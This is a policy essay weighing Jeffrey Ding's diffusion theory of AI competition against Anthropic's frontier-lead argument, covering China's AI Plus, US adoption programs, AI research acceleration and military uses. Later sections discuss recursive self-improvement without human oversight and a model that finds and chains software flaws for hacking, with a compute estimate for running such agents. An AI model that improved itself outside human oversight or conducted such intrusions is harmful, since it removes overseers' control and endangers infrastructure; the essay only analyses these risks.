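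Officials whose superiors judge them by such numbers have a reason to choose generous definitions. Chongqing has a large manufacturing base, so its more ambitious targets may reflect real confidence, but they also make it harder for local officials to report disappointing results. Companies can respond to the targets by buying a chatbot or setting up a demonstration that employees rarely use. Zhu Keli, an economist quoted by Xinhua, warned schools, hospitals and public agencies against rushing to adopt AI because it is fashionable.

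Some of the program's measures are more likely to change what companies do. China has more than 30 pilot bases where companies can see whether an AI product works before buying it. One in Jinan plans 20 demonstrations of AI in industrial software, covering design, production control and business management. If other companies copy the successful demonstrations, the bases will have made AI cheaper for them to adopt. The number of bases does not show whether companies are doing so.

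### Why China is not a clean test of Ding's theory

China is pursuing a frontier strategy alongside its adoption policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) calls this a "dual-track approach", and Chan describes an effort to build everything from chips to applications. The manufacturing plan includes support for high-end training chips, and the government is trying to localize nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain.

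The two efforts also overlap in individual products. UBTECH's robots at Zeekr used a reasoning model based on DeepSeek's R1, so a success in that factory would come partly from frontier research and partly from Liuzhou's investment. Chen expects frontier progress and adoption to reinforce each other. A model that could reason about physical space and movement could make humanoids far more useful, but a company would still need years to learn to manufacture them cheaply.

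Better models may matter less in other parts of manufacturing. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at a State Council think tank, says the main obstacles to using AI at scale in factories are strict requirements for data and reliability, the variety of production processes, and cost, rather than the limitations of large models. If Yang is right, neither a longer American frontier lead nor better Chinese models would have much effect on how quickly Chinese factories adopt AI.

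If Chinese productivity grows quickly over the next decade, economists will have trouble separating the effect of AI Plus from the effects of better models, more chips and older industrial policies. Comparisons within China could help. Two similar cities may have access to the same models but spend different amounts on training or pilot bases, so a lasting difference in their companies' productivity would be better evidence for Ding's theory than the national growth rate.

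## What would a US adoption strategy contain, and would it work?

The United States has no counterpart to AI Plus, but Ding proposed a national strategy with a similar aim in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He argues that Washington is preparing for the wrong kind of race. Many national security officials expect the race to end within a few years, when one country builds AGI. Ding expects countries to compete over decades to spread AI through their economies, and most of the paper is about how the United States should do so.

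The strategy builds on Ding's 2023 recommendations to Congress, which included more support for community colleges that train AI workers, new applied technology centers and field services for small businesses, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment. By March 2025, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Ding was also recommending more places to train AI engineers and more public-private partnerships, and thought "running fast" would serve the US better than restricting China's access to technology. In an interview with the South China Morning Post, *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding described the goal as getting breakthroughs from companies like OpenAI to small and medium-sized businesses in states like Iowa.

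Ding warned Congress that even the most agreeable policies can backfire and that doing nothing is sometimes defensible. A program can also waste money by helping companies that would have adopted AI anyway. The evidence that programs avoid this waste is fairly good for advisory services and weaker for the other proposals. Nearly all of it comes from technologies older than today's AI.

### Training at community colleges

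Community colleges mostly teach people who live near the businesses that might hire them. A machine shop with 30 employees will probably never recruit a machine learning PhD, but it might hire a local graduate who can connect an existing model to the shop's order records and notice when the answers are wrong. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University argues that this applied work takes very different skills from AI research, so the usual policies for attracting researchers will not supply enough people to do it.

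Miami Dade College in Florida already has an applied AI program. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Community Colleges Are Training the Applied AI Workforce*, the dean who oversaw the college's engineering and technology courses recalls setting up a cybersecurity degree there a decade ago. The fastest way was to learn from colleges in Maryland and Washington State, which had centers funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF). AI courses could spread the same way, since a college that copies a tested curriculum avoids much of the work of designing one.

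Colleges also need people who can teach the courses. If each instructor teaches AI to 100 students a year, one who prepares 20 other instructors could reach 2,000 students through them. The Computing Research Association's *The Role of Community Colleges in Expanding Capacity in Undergraduate AI Education* (2026) calls this approach essential. It also recommends giving students access to advanced computing and keeping close ties with local employers.

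The best evidence on job training concerns wages. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, by the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviews randomized trials of programs that prepared low-wage workers for jobs in particular industries. The successful programs raised earnings by more than a tenth. Well-designed training can therefore help workers, but these results do not show that it leads employers to adopt more technology. Ding's statistical comparison of countries addresses that link more directly because it connects software-engineering skills with computerization. But countries with many software engineers also tend to differ from others in income and in how companies are run.

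### Advisers for small manufacturers

The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports that companies find AI harder to apply than other digital technologies, and that few small manufacturers had adopted it. A field service sends an adviser to a factory to work out where AI could reduce waste or delays, and to help the owner choose a product and train the staff.

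The United States already has such a service, the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, with centers in every state and Puerto Rico. The federal government pays half the cost, and states, local governments and private sources cover the rest, according to ITIF's *MEP Program Critical for Small Manufacturers Underpinning America's Manufacturing Revival* (2025). The centers now assess whether manufacturers are ready for AI and help them plan its use. NIST, the federal standards agency that runs the partnership, credits the Georgia center with helping CJB Industries use AI to improve quality and cut costs, although we can't tell from this success story what the company would have done without help.

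Ronald Jarmin, an economist at the Census Bureau, made a more careful comparison in *Evaluating the Impact of Manufacturing Extension on Productivity Growth* (1999). He matched the records of extension centers with census data and compared the centers' clients with other plants. Between 1987 and 1992, labor productivity grew by 3.4 to 16 percent more at the plants that got help, depending on the statistical method. Owners who ask for advice may be more ambitious than those who don't, and Jarmin's corrections may not have fully accounted for this.

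A randomized trial avoids that problem. In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave several months of free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. Productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year compared with plants that received only a brief assessment. American manufacturers would probably gain less because they are better managed on average. The advice also concerned inventory and quality control, not AI. Still, the two studies together make it likely that good advice raises productivity in small and medium-sized plants.

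A bigger difficulty is scale. Congress gave the extension partnership about $175 million for fiscal 2024. If other sources matched that amount, each AI project cost $30,000 in adviser time, and the centers did nothing else, they could complete about 11,700 projects a year. Reaching each of the roughly 240,000 US manufacturing firms once would take about 20 years, and the earliest advice would be out of date long before then.

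The federal government could reach more businesses through existing networks. NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* lists the Cooperative Extension System, which has long advised farmers, along with small-business development centers, libraries and colleges. Workshop participants said these networks lacked the staff, training and steady funding to add AI to their work. They thought funding would help most if it were spent on training the advisers and librarians, who could then help everyone else.

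### Applied technology centers

Some companies need both advice and a place to test new technology. A food processor may want to know whether a camera system can find damaged packages at full production speed, but it can't stop its line for a month to run the test. It could test the system on shared equipment at an applied technology center, with engineers who have set up similar systems before.

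Germany's Fraunhofer institutes are the best-known example. They do contract research for companies as well as government, so their engineers spend much of their time on problems that customers pay them to solve. In *Do Companies Benefit from Public Research Organizations?* (2019), Diego Comin and colleagues found that companies that worked more with Fraunhofer later had faster growth in sales and productivity. That supports the case for such centers. However, a company has to recognize a technical problem and be able to pay for help before it signs a contract, so the result may not hold for the small firms that adopt technology last.

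Britain's High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a group of applied research centers, employs more than 3,500 engineers, scientists and other staff. According to the National Academies' *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026), its sites also house the British equivalent of the extension partnership. A company could therefore go to one site both to test a machine and to get help installing it. The Manufacturing USA institutes have no comparable in-house staff.

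Manufacturing USA is also small for a country with such a large manufacturing sector. Three federal agencies together spend $100 million to $160 million a year on it. In 2022 the institutes attracted $307 million on top of $109 million in base federal funding, which the program's annual report presents as a match of 2.8 to 1. But as the National Academies quote the report, the $307 million also includes federal money, so the ratio overstates how much companies and states contributed.

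NIST's *Advanced Manufacturing Update* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024 the institutes gave more than 206,700 people some knowledge or skills in advanced manufacturing and ran more than 870 major research projects. These figures count activity, much like the targets in China's manufacturing plan. To judge whether the institutes increase adoption, Congress would need to know how many of the companies involved changed their production afterward, and how many similar companies did so without the institutes' help.

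### An office to assess technology

The Office of Technology Assessment studied technical questions for Congress from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Ding wants to bring it back because Washington needs more balanced assessments of where the United States and China stand. Think tanks on the left and right have supported the idea.

A new office could commission matching surveys of American and Chinese businesses, which do not yet exist, but it would not help a factory choose software. Some of this work might not need a new agency, because the Government Accountability Office already provides Congress with technology assessments. No study shows that the old office sped up the adoption of any technology, and the argument for reviving it is that it would help Congress make better decisions.

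### What Washington has done

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 identified slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It proposed regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try AI under close supervision and lighter rules. It also called for more AI training in federally supported education and for tax guidance that would make it easier for employers to pay for AI courses. An executive order in April 2025 had already set up a task force on AI education and promoted teacher training and apprenticeships. *NIST Launches Center for AI in Manufacturing* (Weber, December 2025) reported that NIST was investing $20 million in two centers to advance the use of AI in manufacturing.

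In the South China Morning Post interview, Ding welcomed the Action Plan's attention to adoption but compared it to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out." He thought the administration had done much more harm than good to the country's ability to spread AI over the next few decades.

The administration's treatment of the extension partnership supports this criticism. In April 2025 the Commerce Department declined to renew funding for ten state centers, including Iowa's, then temporarily restored the money after protests. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the White House proposed ending the federal contribution. The two new AI centers will cost about a ninth of what the partnership received in a single year, so they could not make up for its loss.

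The record on research is more mixed. The same budget proposed cutting the NSF by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) reports that federal spending on AI research had leveled off at about $3.3 billion a year over the previous four years, a period that began under Biden. Science agencies had also received far less than the CHIPS and Science Act authorized. Ding has criticized Washington for turning to research spending too readily, but the NSF also funds some of the community college programs he favors, so cutting its budget can hurt adoption as well as invention.

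The administration has a reasonable case for putting less weight on public programs. The Action Plan attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care partly to complicated regulation, distrust and unclear standards. A hospital that cannot tell whether it may legally use a diagnostic tool gains little from employees who know how to operate it. Regulatory sandboxes might help, and they cost much less than training thousands of people. Congress also originally expected the extension centers to become self-supporting, so cutting their federal funding is not simply an attack on technology. But a center that depends on fees has a reason to favor larger clients over the small firms that most need its help.

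Congress could choose a steadier policy. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two coalitions that might form there. One would unite progressives and populists who want to restrain technology companies and slow AI development, and the other would unite pragmatists from both parties who want faster adoption. Training programs and advisory services take years to build up, so they would benefit more than most policies from a coalition that lasted beyond one president.

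### Foreign students and the fall in computing enrollment

Immigration policy affects the supply of engineers faster than new college programs can. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks and announced that it would aggressively revoke the visas of some Chinese students. Trump later said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. That September the administration put a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for skilled workers outside the country, arguing that companies had used the program to replace Americans with cheaper foreign labor. The Institute of International Education found that new international enrollment fell 17 percent that autumn.

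Protecting American workers from losing their jobs to cheaper replacements is a legitimate aim, but the fee creates a problem for adoption. A parts supplier in Ohio probably cannot pay $100,000 to hire someone with rare skills, though a large software company may be able to. The diffusion view gives particular weight to businesses like that supplier.

American students are also turning away from the subject. Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science programs fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported by Business Standard. Over two years, undergraduate programs lost 18 percent of their students and graduate programs lost 27 percent. The undergraduate decline must have been about 7 percent in the first year, so it is accelerating. Total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students is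 not the cause.

Press reports link the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. Visa policy may also have contributed, especially in graduate programs, which enroll many foreign students. If the cause is mainly the job market, new places at community colleges will not raise enrollment much by themselves, because students who doubt they will find work may not sign up.

Fewer computing students may not mean fewer people who can apply AI. An accounting or nursing student might learn enough to improve the work of a small office without being counted as a computing student. But Ding argues that, for earlier technologies, a specialized engineering discipline made each invention easier for ordinary businesses to adopt. A long decline in computer science enrollment would test whether AI adoption also depends on such a discipline.

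### Public trust and AI literacy

Both of the broader adoption plans published in 2025 and 2026 emphasize public opinion more than Ding does. The Atlantic Council's plan came from a 19-member commission. Thirteen of the members worked for technology companies, most of which sell AI products or the equipment that runs them. The plan gives innovation and adoption equal priority, while Ding's strategy puts adoption first, so the two would lead to different spending if the budget couldn't cover both research computing and small-business advisers.

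The commission describes its recommendations as directional rather than prescriptive. It wants more federal research money, wider training, immigration reform, and better government procurement so that federal agencies can become early users of AI. It also proposes a national scorecard to track progress, which could provide some of the information Ding wants from the Office of Technology Assessment, although the commission notes that the government has been shrinking its statistical agencies.

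The other plan is *Rethinking the Global AI Race*, a Just Security essay that the think tank CNAS republished in July 2025. It argues for AI education from early schooling through retirement, partly because the armed forces and intelligence agencies could then recruit from a larger pool of capable people. It also suggests that libraries hold regular AI demonstrations, modeled on the events the Rural Electrification Administration held in the 1930s to show farm families that electricity was safe and that appliances such as refrigerators were useful.

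That history also shows the limits of demonstrations. The Rural Electrification Administration lent money to build power lines, and a farmer who admired a refrigerator at one of its events could use one only after a line reached the farm. The essay partly addresses this by also proposing that the government reward companies for supplying useful tools to communities that lack them. For example, a town with few medical specialists could use AI to help diagnose uncommon illnesses and spare patients a long journey, though it would still need clinicians to act on the result.

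Americans are unusually wary of AI. The Atlantic Council cites a Stanford report in which 38 percent of Americans were excited about products that use AI, compared with about 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. The commission concludes that the United States cannot compete without public trust. Yet it also cites a survey in which more than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI every day or every week, even as they grew less hopeful and angrier about it. People evidently use a technology they dislike if it helps them. Distrust may matter more where objectors can stop others from using AI, as when a town votes on a data center or parents oppose an AI tutor in their children's school.

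### Would companies adopt AI without help?

American businesses have strong reasons to adopt useful technology on their own. In a 2025 survey by the digital manufacturing group of NAM, an industry association that favors light-touch federal AI policy, 51 percent of manufacturers said they already used AI and 80 percent thought it would be vital to their business by 2030. The survey probably overrepresents firms interested in digital technology, but much of the spread of AI in the United States so far has happened without help from extension agents.

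CSIS's *It's Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* replies that good inventions often fail to spread by themselves. European carmakers had decades of engineering success before the First World War and introduced improvements such as the steering wheel. But roads were poor, and companies such as Daimler made less than one car per worker, so cars remained expensive and served a small market. The example supports public spending on complements such as roads. It supports advisory services less strongly, because a private company, Ford, did the most to make cars cheap.

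Small firms take longer to recover the fixed cost of adopting AI. Suppose that finding and setting up the right system costs $40,000 and saves $1,000 a year for each employee. A company with 1,000 employees recovers the money in about two weeks. A shop with 20 employees needs two years, and its owner doesn't know whether the system will work. If an adviser has already solved the same problem for similar shops and can do it for $5,000, the shop recovers the money in three months.

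A private consultant could offer the same service and often will. Public money is most justified where the consultant cannot collect enough of the benefit. The first shop in a region to try a system may show its competitors what works while bearing the whole cost of any failure, and a company that trains an employee may lose that person to a rival. Companies will therefore spend less on experiments and training than would be best for the region. Lack of information is another reason for public support. In the Indian textile trial, some owners had never heard of the practices that would help them or did not believe they would be profitable.

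These arguments justify public demonstrations, general training and help for small firms, but not paying a large bank to buy chatbots. The larger problem is that many companies already use AI but only lightly, and subsidies that just add more users would not fix that.

### Do better models make skilled adopters unnecessary?

Unlike electricity, AI may be able to help with its own adoption. An AI agent can read a company's files, suggest where to begin, write software to connect its systems and teach employees to use the result. If an agent did the setup in the earlier example for $2,000, the shop with 20 employees would recover its money in about five weeks without a public adviser.

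The most serious objection to Ding's emphasis on engineers is that AI tools may take over the work engineers are trained to do. The objection is strongest for routine programming, which was once one of the main reasons a small company needed a specialist. If a community college spends five years building a degree in today's AI tools, AI could easily have taken over the main skill it teaches by the time students graduate.

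Other parts of adoption depend less on the model's capability. The Atlantic Council notes that organizations often have poor data or keep it in separate systems that don't work together. An agent may be able to combine two sets of records, but it can't detect that the night shift has been entering the wrong product codes unless someone tells it or the error leaves a trace. Managers also have to decide who may approve an AI system's work, which jobs to change, and who is responsible if the system orders the wrong steel. The Mercatus Center describes this kind of adaptation as innovation in its own right, made up of many small changes that are hard to track.

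Better models change what a skills program should teach. People who understand a trade and can check an agent's work are likely to remain useful for longer than people trained to operate one product. Short courses for experienced workers would also be easier to revise than four-year degrees, and advisers can change what they recommend as soon as the tools change.

Washington could test how much small manufacturers still need human help to adopt AI. Extension centers have too few advisers to serve them all, so they could assign advisers to applicants by lottery. Some firms would get an adviser and a good AI agent, while others would get only the agent. If productivity two years later were about the same in both groups, the government could spend much less on advisers and concentrate on giving small firms access to AI. If the firms with advisers did clearly better, Congress would have evidence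 that a shortage of skilled people still limits adoption, and a much stronger reason to pay for more advisers.

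## What if AI changes economies and armies within a few years?

Colleges and advisory services take years to build, which is fast enough if AI takes decades to have its full effect. Ding based his theory on technologies that did take decades, but none of them could do research, write its own software or teach a factory owner how to use it. If AI transforms economies and armies by 2030, a country with a two-year lead in frontier AI might gain a lasting advantage before its rival could catch up by training workers better and adopting AI more widely.

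### Anthropic's short window

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this case. It describes two versions of 2028, when the company expects "transformative AI" to have arrived. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and China cannot match that year's American releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Chinese models are a few months behind, Chinese businesses and government agencies adopt them quickly, and Huawei and Alibaba run data centers across much of the developing world. Anthropic thinks the outcome depends largely on whether Washington closes the gaps in the chip controls and stops distillation while it still can.

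The company sees four fronts in the competition: model intelligence, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during economic upheaval. It ranks intelligence first because it expects the best models to cause the largest geopolitical changes and attract the most users.

That ranking is close to the leading-sector view, but Anthropic accepts part of Ding's theory. It says China could make up for weaker models by building them into its economy and security services faster, and it lists faster adoption among the conditions for American success. Yet its three groups of proposals concern chips and chipmaking tools, distillation, and exports of American AI, and none of them would help an American hospital or parts supplier start using AI.

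Anthropic is confident that a lead would last because more compute speeds up AI research. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms. As models take over more of the research, the developer with the most compute can also run the most AI models as researchers. Better models would then speed up research in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. Armed forces could field a new capability in targeting or drone swarms "in weeks, not years."

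### Ding's reply

Ding replied about two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter, ChinAI. He compared Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma and began with its forecasts. In January 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but the company was now writing about 2028. Ding has been hearing since 2017 that such AI is two years away.

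The complaint is fair about the field's history but weaker about Anthropic. When Ding wrote, the period Amodei had named had not yet ended. The later end of the forecast had become one year later over 16 months, so the predicted date was still getting closer. A forecast that is a year or two early can still be far more accurate than an expectation of decades.

Ding's main objection is that AI might spread slowly even after a powerful model exists. His book traced more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them spread slowly. As an example of what could slow AI, he used OpenAI's account of building a software product without hand-written code. The project's three engineers had to change how they worked. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code from their AI agents. Their main job became designing the agents' working environment, specifying their goals and setting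 up ways to check the results. Ding asked readers to imagine every company and military unit making similar changes.

The example also supports the view that AI could change economies quickly. Three people reorganized their work around agents and completed a product, which is a much faster adjustment than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. Their team was small and worked for the company that made the model. A bank with forty-year-old software and thousands of employees would have more to change. But new firms can organize around agents from the start and take customers from the bank, so the economy could change faster than its older companies do.

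A reader who admired Ding's book objected in the comments that he had not taken seriously the chance that AI could improve massively in a short time. The reader wrote that, apart from one sentence, Ding dismissed recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its successors, in which each advance could speed up the next. The criticism is largely right, because although Ding mentioned the possibility, he answered it with evidence about organizational change in a software team. Recursive self-improvement would happen first inside a handful of AI companies and would not need wider adoption to begin.

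Ding and Anthropic are partly arguing about different speeds. Models can improve quickly while companies adopt them slowly, and even quick adoption may not raise output much. A frontier lead brings broad economic power soon only if model improvement, adoption and output growth are all fast.

### How quickly are models improving?

Capability growth has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of this in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

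More dramatic data came from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast.

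This does not necessarily mean that models are becoming useful seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) notes that pretraining loss leaves this stage out entirely.

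Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures") reports that OpenAI's loss broke from its trend but two broader capability indexes did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

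The sudden fall may also have an ordinary cause. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of human research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If that is the cause, the recent rate probably won't last, although the better models will remain.

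If AI progress speeds up, a frontier lead of the same number of months becomes a larger gap in capability. Suppose the best American model improves by 10 points a year on some index and the best Chinese model is seven months behind. The gap is about 6 points. If both countries' models start improving by 20 points a year, a seven-month lead becomes a gap of about 12 points. Measuring the lead in months can therefore understate how much more an American company or government agency can do with the better model.

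### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Rhodium Group treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI helps engineers write code and run chips more efficiently, as it has for years. At the other, models build their successors without human intervention, which is not yet possible but may be near. Rhodium sees the central question about export controls as whether this full automation would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

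Anthropic is well along the spectrum. According to Infobae, the company reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90 percent of its code contributions in September, and that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But code is a poor measure of research, which also involves choosing problems, running experiments and judging results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined an earlier eightfold increase in code merged per day. Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents had probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers could accomplish.

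METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal test results, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and the team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of it.

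The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

Doubling the rate of AI progress would require much more than doubling research work, as Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In a simplified version of the calculation, training compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so researchers have to improve algorithms three times as fast.

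AI research requires both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output in a common economic model is proportional to the square root of the product of labor and compute. Tripling output with the same compute then takes nine times as much labor. Cotra's range is four to nine times at the start, rising to perhaps ten after several months because the easiest discoveries come first. Anthropic employees informally put their speed-up at about 12 times. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same simplified calculation gives only about three times as much labor, so the result depends heavily on an uncertain starting point.

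Google DeepMind found much less. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, concluded that AI research and development had not significantly accelerated from end to end. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet humans still had to guide or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. In an interview published by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both could be true if AI is making up for progress that Google would otherwise have lost as new ideas became harder to find.

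Google and Anthropic measure progress differently, so the contrast between them may be smaller than it looks. If Google really gets much less help from AI than Anthropic does, despite its excellent models and engineers, that partly supports Ding. It would mean that the way a company organizes its work matters even in the industry best prepared to use AI.

AI may have had little to do with Anthropic's acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's similar increase came in late 2025, so it might be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR's team thought other causes were important in late 2025 but believed AI had become the main one by October 2026. Anthropic redacted the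 reasons for that judgment, so nostalgebraist's explanation remains possible. That explanation will look much less likely if Anthropic's pace increases again without another new training method.

Even a real doubling need not lead to ever-faster progress. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson describes a loop in which better models do more research, which improves the models further. The loop accelerates only if each round improves the models enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next. Davidson thinks the evidence rules out the strictest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large speed-up, but compute could still become the limit later.

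If compute becomes the limit, progress will accelerate less, but the country with more chips should keep its lead, as Anthropic expects. If it doesn't, progress could accelerate sharply and turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. But a Chinese developer with fewer chips could also start its own self-improvement loop, so chip controls would help mainly by delaying it. The leader might also choose to slow down. Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because they are still uncertain how to align AI with human intentions.

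### Adoption and output

Ordinary companies have adopted AI faster than companies once adopted electricity, but most executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used it lightly and had seen no effect on productivity. That fits Ding's expectation of a delay. But a forty-year delay looks less likely for AI than it was for electricity, because so many people already have the tools and some experience with them.

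The diffusion view is compatible with fast progress in AI models. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will still determine how quickly society changes. In their example from medicine, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

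Suppose a drug needs three years of discovery and seven years of testing. If AI reduced discovery to a day, the drug would still take seven years to reach patients. Making discovery about a thousand times as fast would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. Better models could not improve on that unless they also shortened the testing. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study whether simulations and new regulatory procedures could make trials faster.

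They also take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that most tests measure it well. AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR's *Notes* includes a similar finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests.

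Such results show why a company may need people to check an agent's work, but the tests have to be repeated because models are changing quickly. Agents don't need to work alone to be valuable. If METR is right, agents had already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic while people still directed the research. A law firm or manufacturer might get a similar benefit from AI that could not run the business by itself.

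National output shows no comparable change so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that American nonfarm businesses produced 2.1 percent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which was at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity should be growing faster if an AI-driven boom were already under way.

The 2.1 percent figure is evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but Anthropic's paper did not make that claim. The figure is much weaker evidence about 2028. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity, which would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. Output statistics also reflect changes companies have already made, while Anthropic's argument is about models that do not exist yet.

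### Can an army adopt AI in weeks?

A government could accept all of this and still restrict chips, since it justifies the controls mainly by national security and Ding built his theory to explain economic growth. But Ding has also studied military power. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue that theories of military innovation concentrate on narrow developments such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers and neglect technologies like electricity, whose effects are broader and take longer to appear. In their account, these technologies favor armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) also compared AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile, a submarine or a tank.

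In ChinAI, Ding writes that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communication, transportation and logistics rather than the most eye-catching weapons. He therefore thinks Anthropic pays too much attention to drone swarms. To support its claim about weeks, Anthropic cites the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing military technology now takes weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated how far AI is integrated into drones there, and that many problems must be solved before AI drones can operate at scale.

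Both could be right about different kinds of change. An army that has 10,000 drones with suitable onboard computers could install a better target-recognition model within weeks. An army without such drones must first buy them, secure their radio links, train crews and decide who may authorize an attack, which could take years after the model is ready. Anthropic's claim is therefore most plausible for software updates to equipment already in service and least plausible for reorganizing a whole military.

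Anthropic points out that China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate unmanned vehicles. Many American officials worry that China can move civilian technology into military use more easily than the United States can. Ding disputes this too. In a forthcoming *Security Studies* paper quoted in ChinAI, he uses a four-part measure of how efficiently a country shares technologies, facilities and personnel between military and industrial purposes, and China is significantly behind the United States on it. He also thinks the American military probably leads the world in using private companies to adopt cloud computing.

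If Ding is right, Washington has less reason to fear that China will gain military superiority with AI models nearly as good as America's. But an American lead in frontier models would also be more valuable, because the American military would be better able to use it. A measure of overall efficiency is a poor guide to how well a country would carry out a single urgent project. A government that is slow to share technology across thousands of military contractors may still be able to give one unit the engineers, chips and models it needs.

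### Does finding software flaws need wide adoption?

Offensive hacking is the hardest case for the diffusion view because a country could use AI for it without adopting AI widely. A factory has to change many people's jobs to benefit, while an intelligence service could give one model to a small team. The model searches a program for flaws and combines several into a way of breaking in, and the team chooses the targets.

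Anthropic says its Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected partners in April 2026, could find software flaws and combine them without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first access and could have used it against critical American infrastructure. Ding concedes that this argument has "some validity", since Chinese rules may require AI companies to report flaws to the government. But according to a study he cites, the rules are unclear about who must report, and the responsible ministry may be unable to handle so many reports. These obstacles might slow routine reporting, but they would hardly stop a security agency from asking a company directly for its best model.

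The controls can do little to stop a country from using a hacking model it already has. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip and 50 percent utilization, 760 H200s could process about 33 billion tokens a day. That would be enough to run about 330 hacking agents, even if each used 100 million tokens a day, a hundred times the earlier assumption for an office agent. Smugglers have probably brought China far more chips than that. The controls can help only by delaying the training of a hacking model. There is some evidence of a gap, since British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks, but they did not establish that the controls caused the gap.

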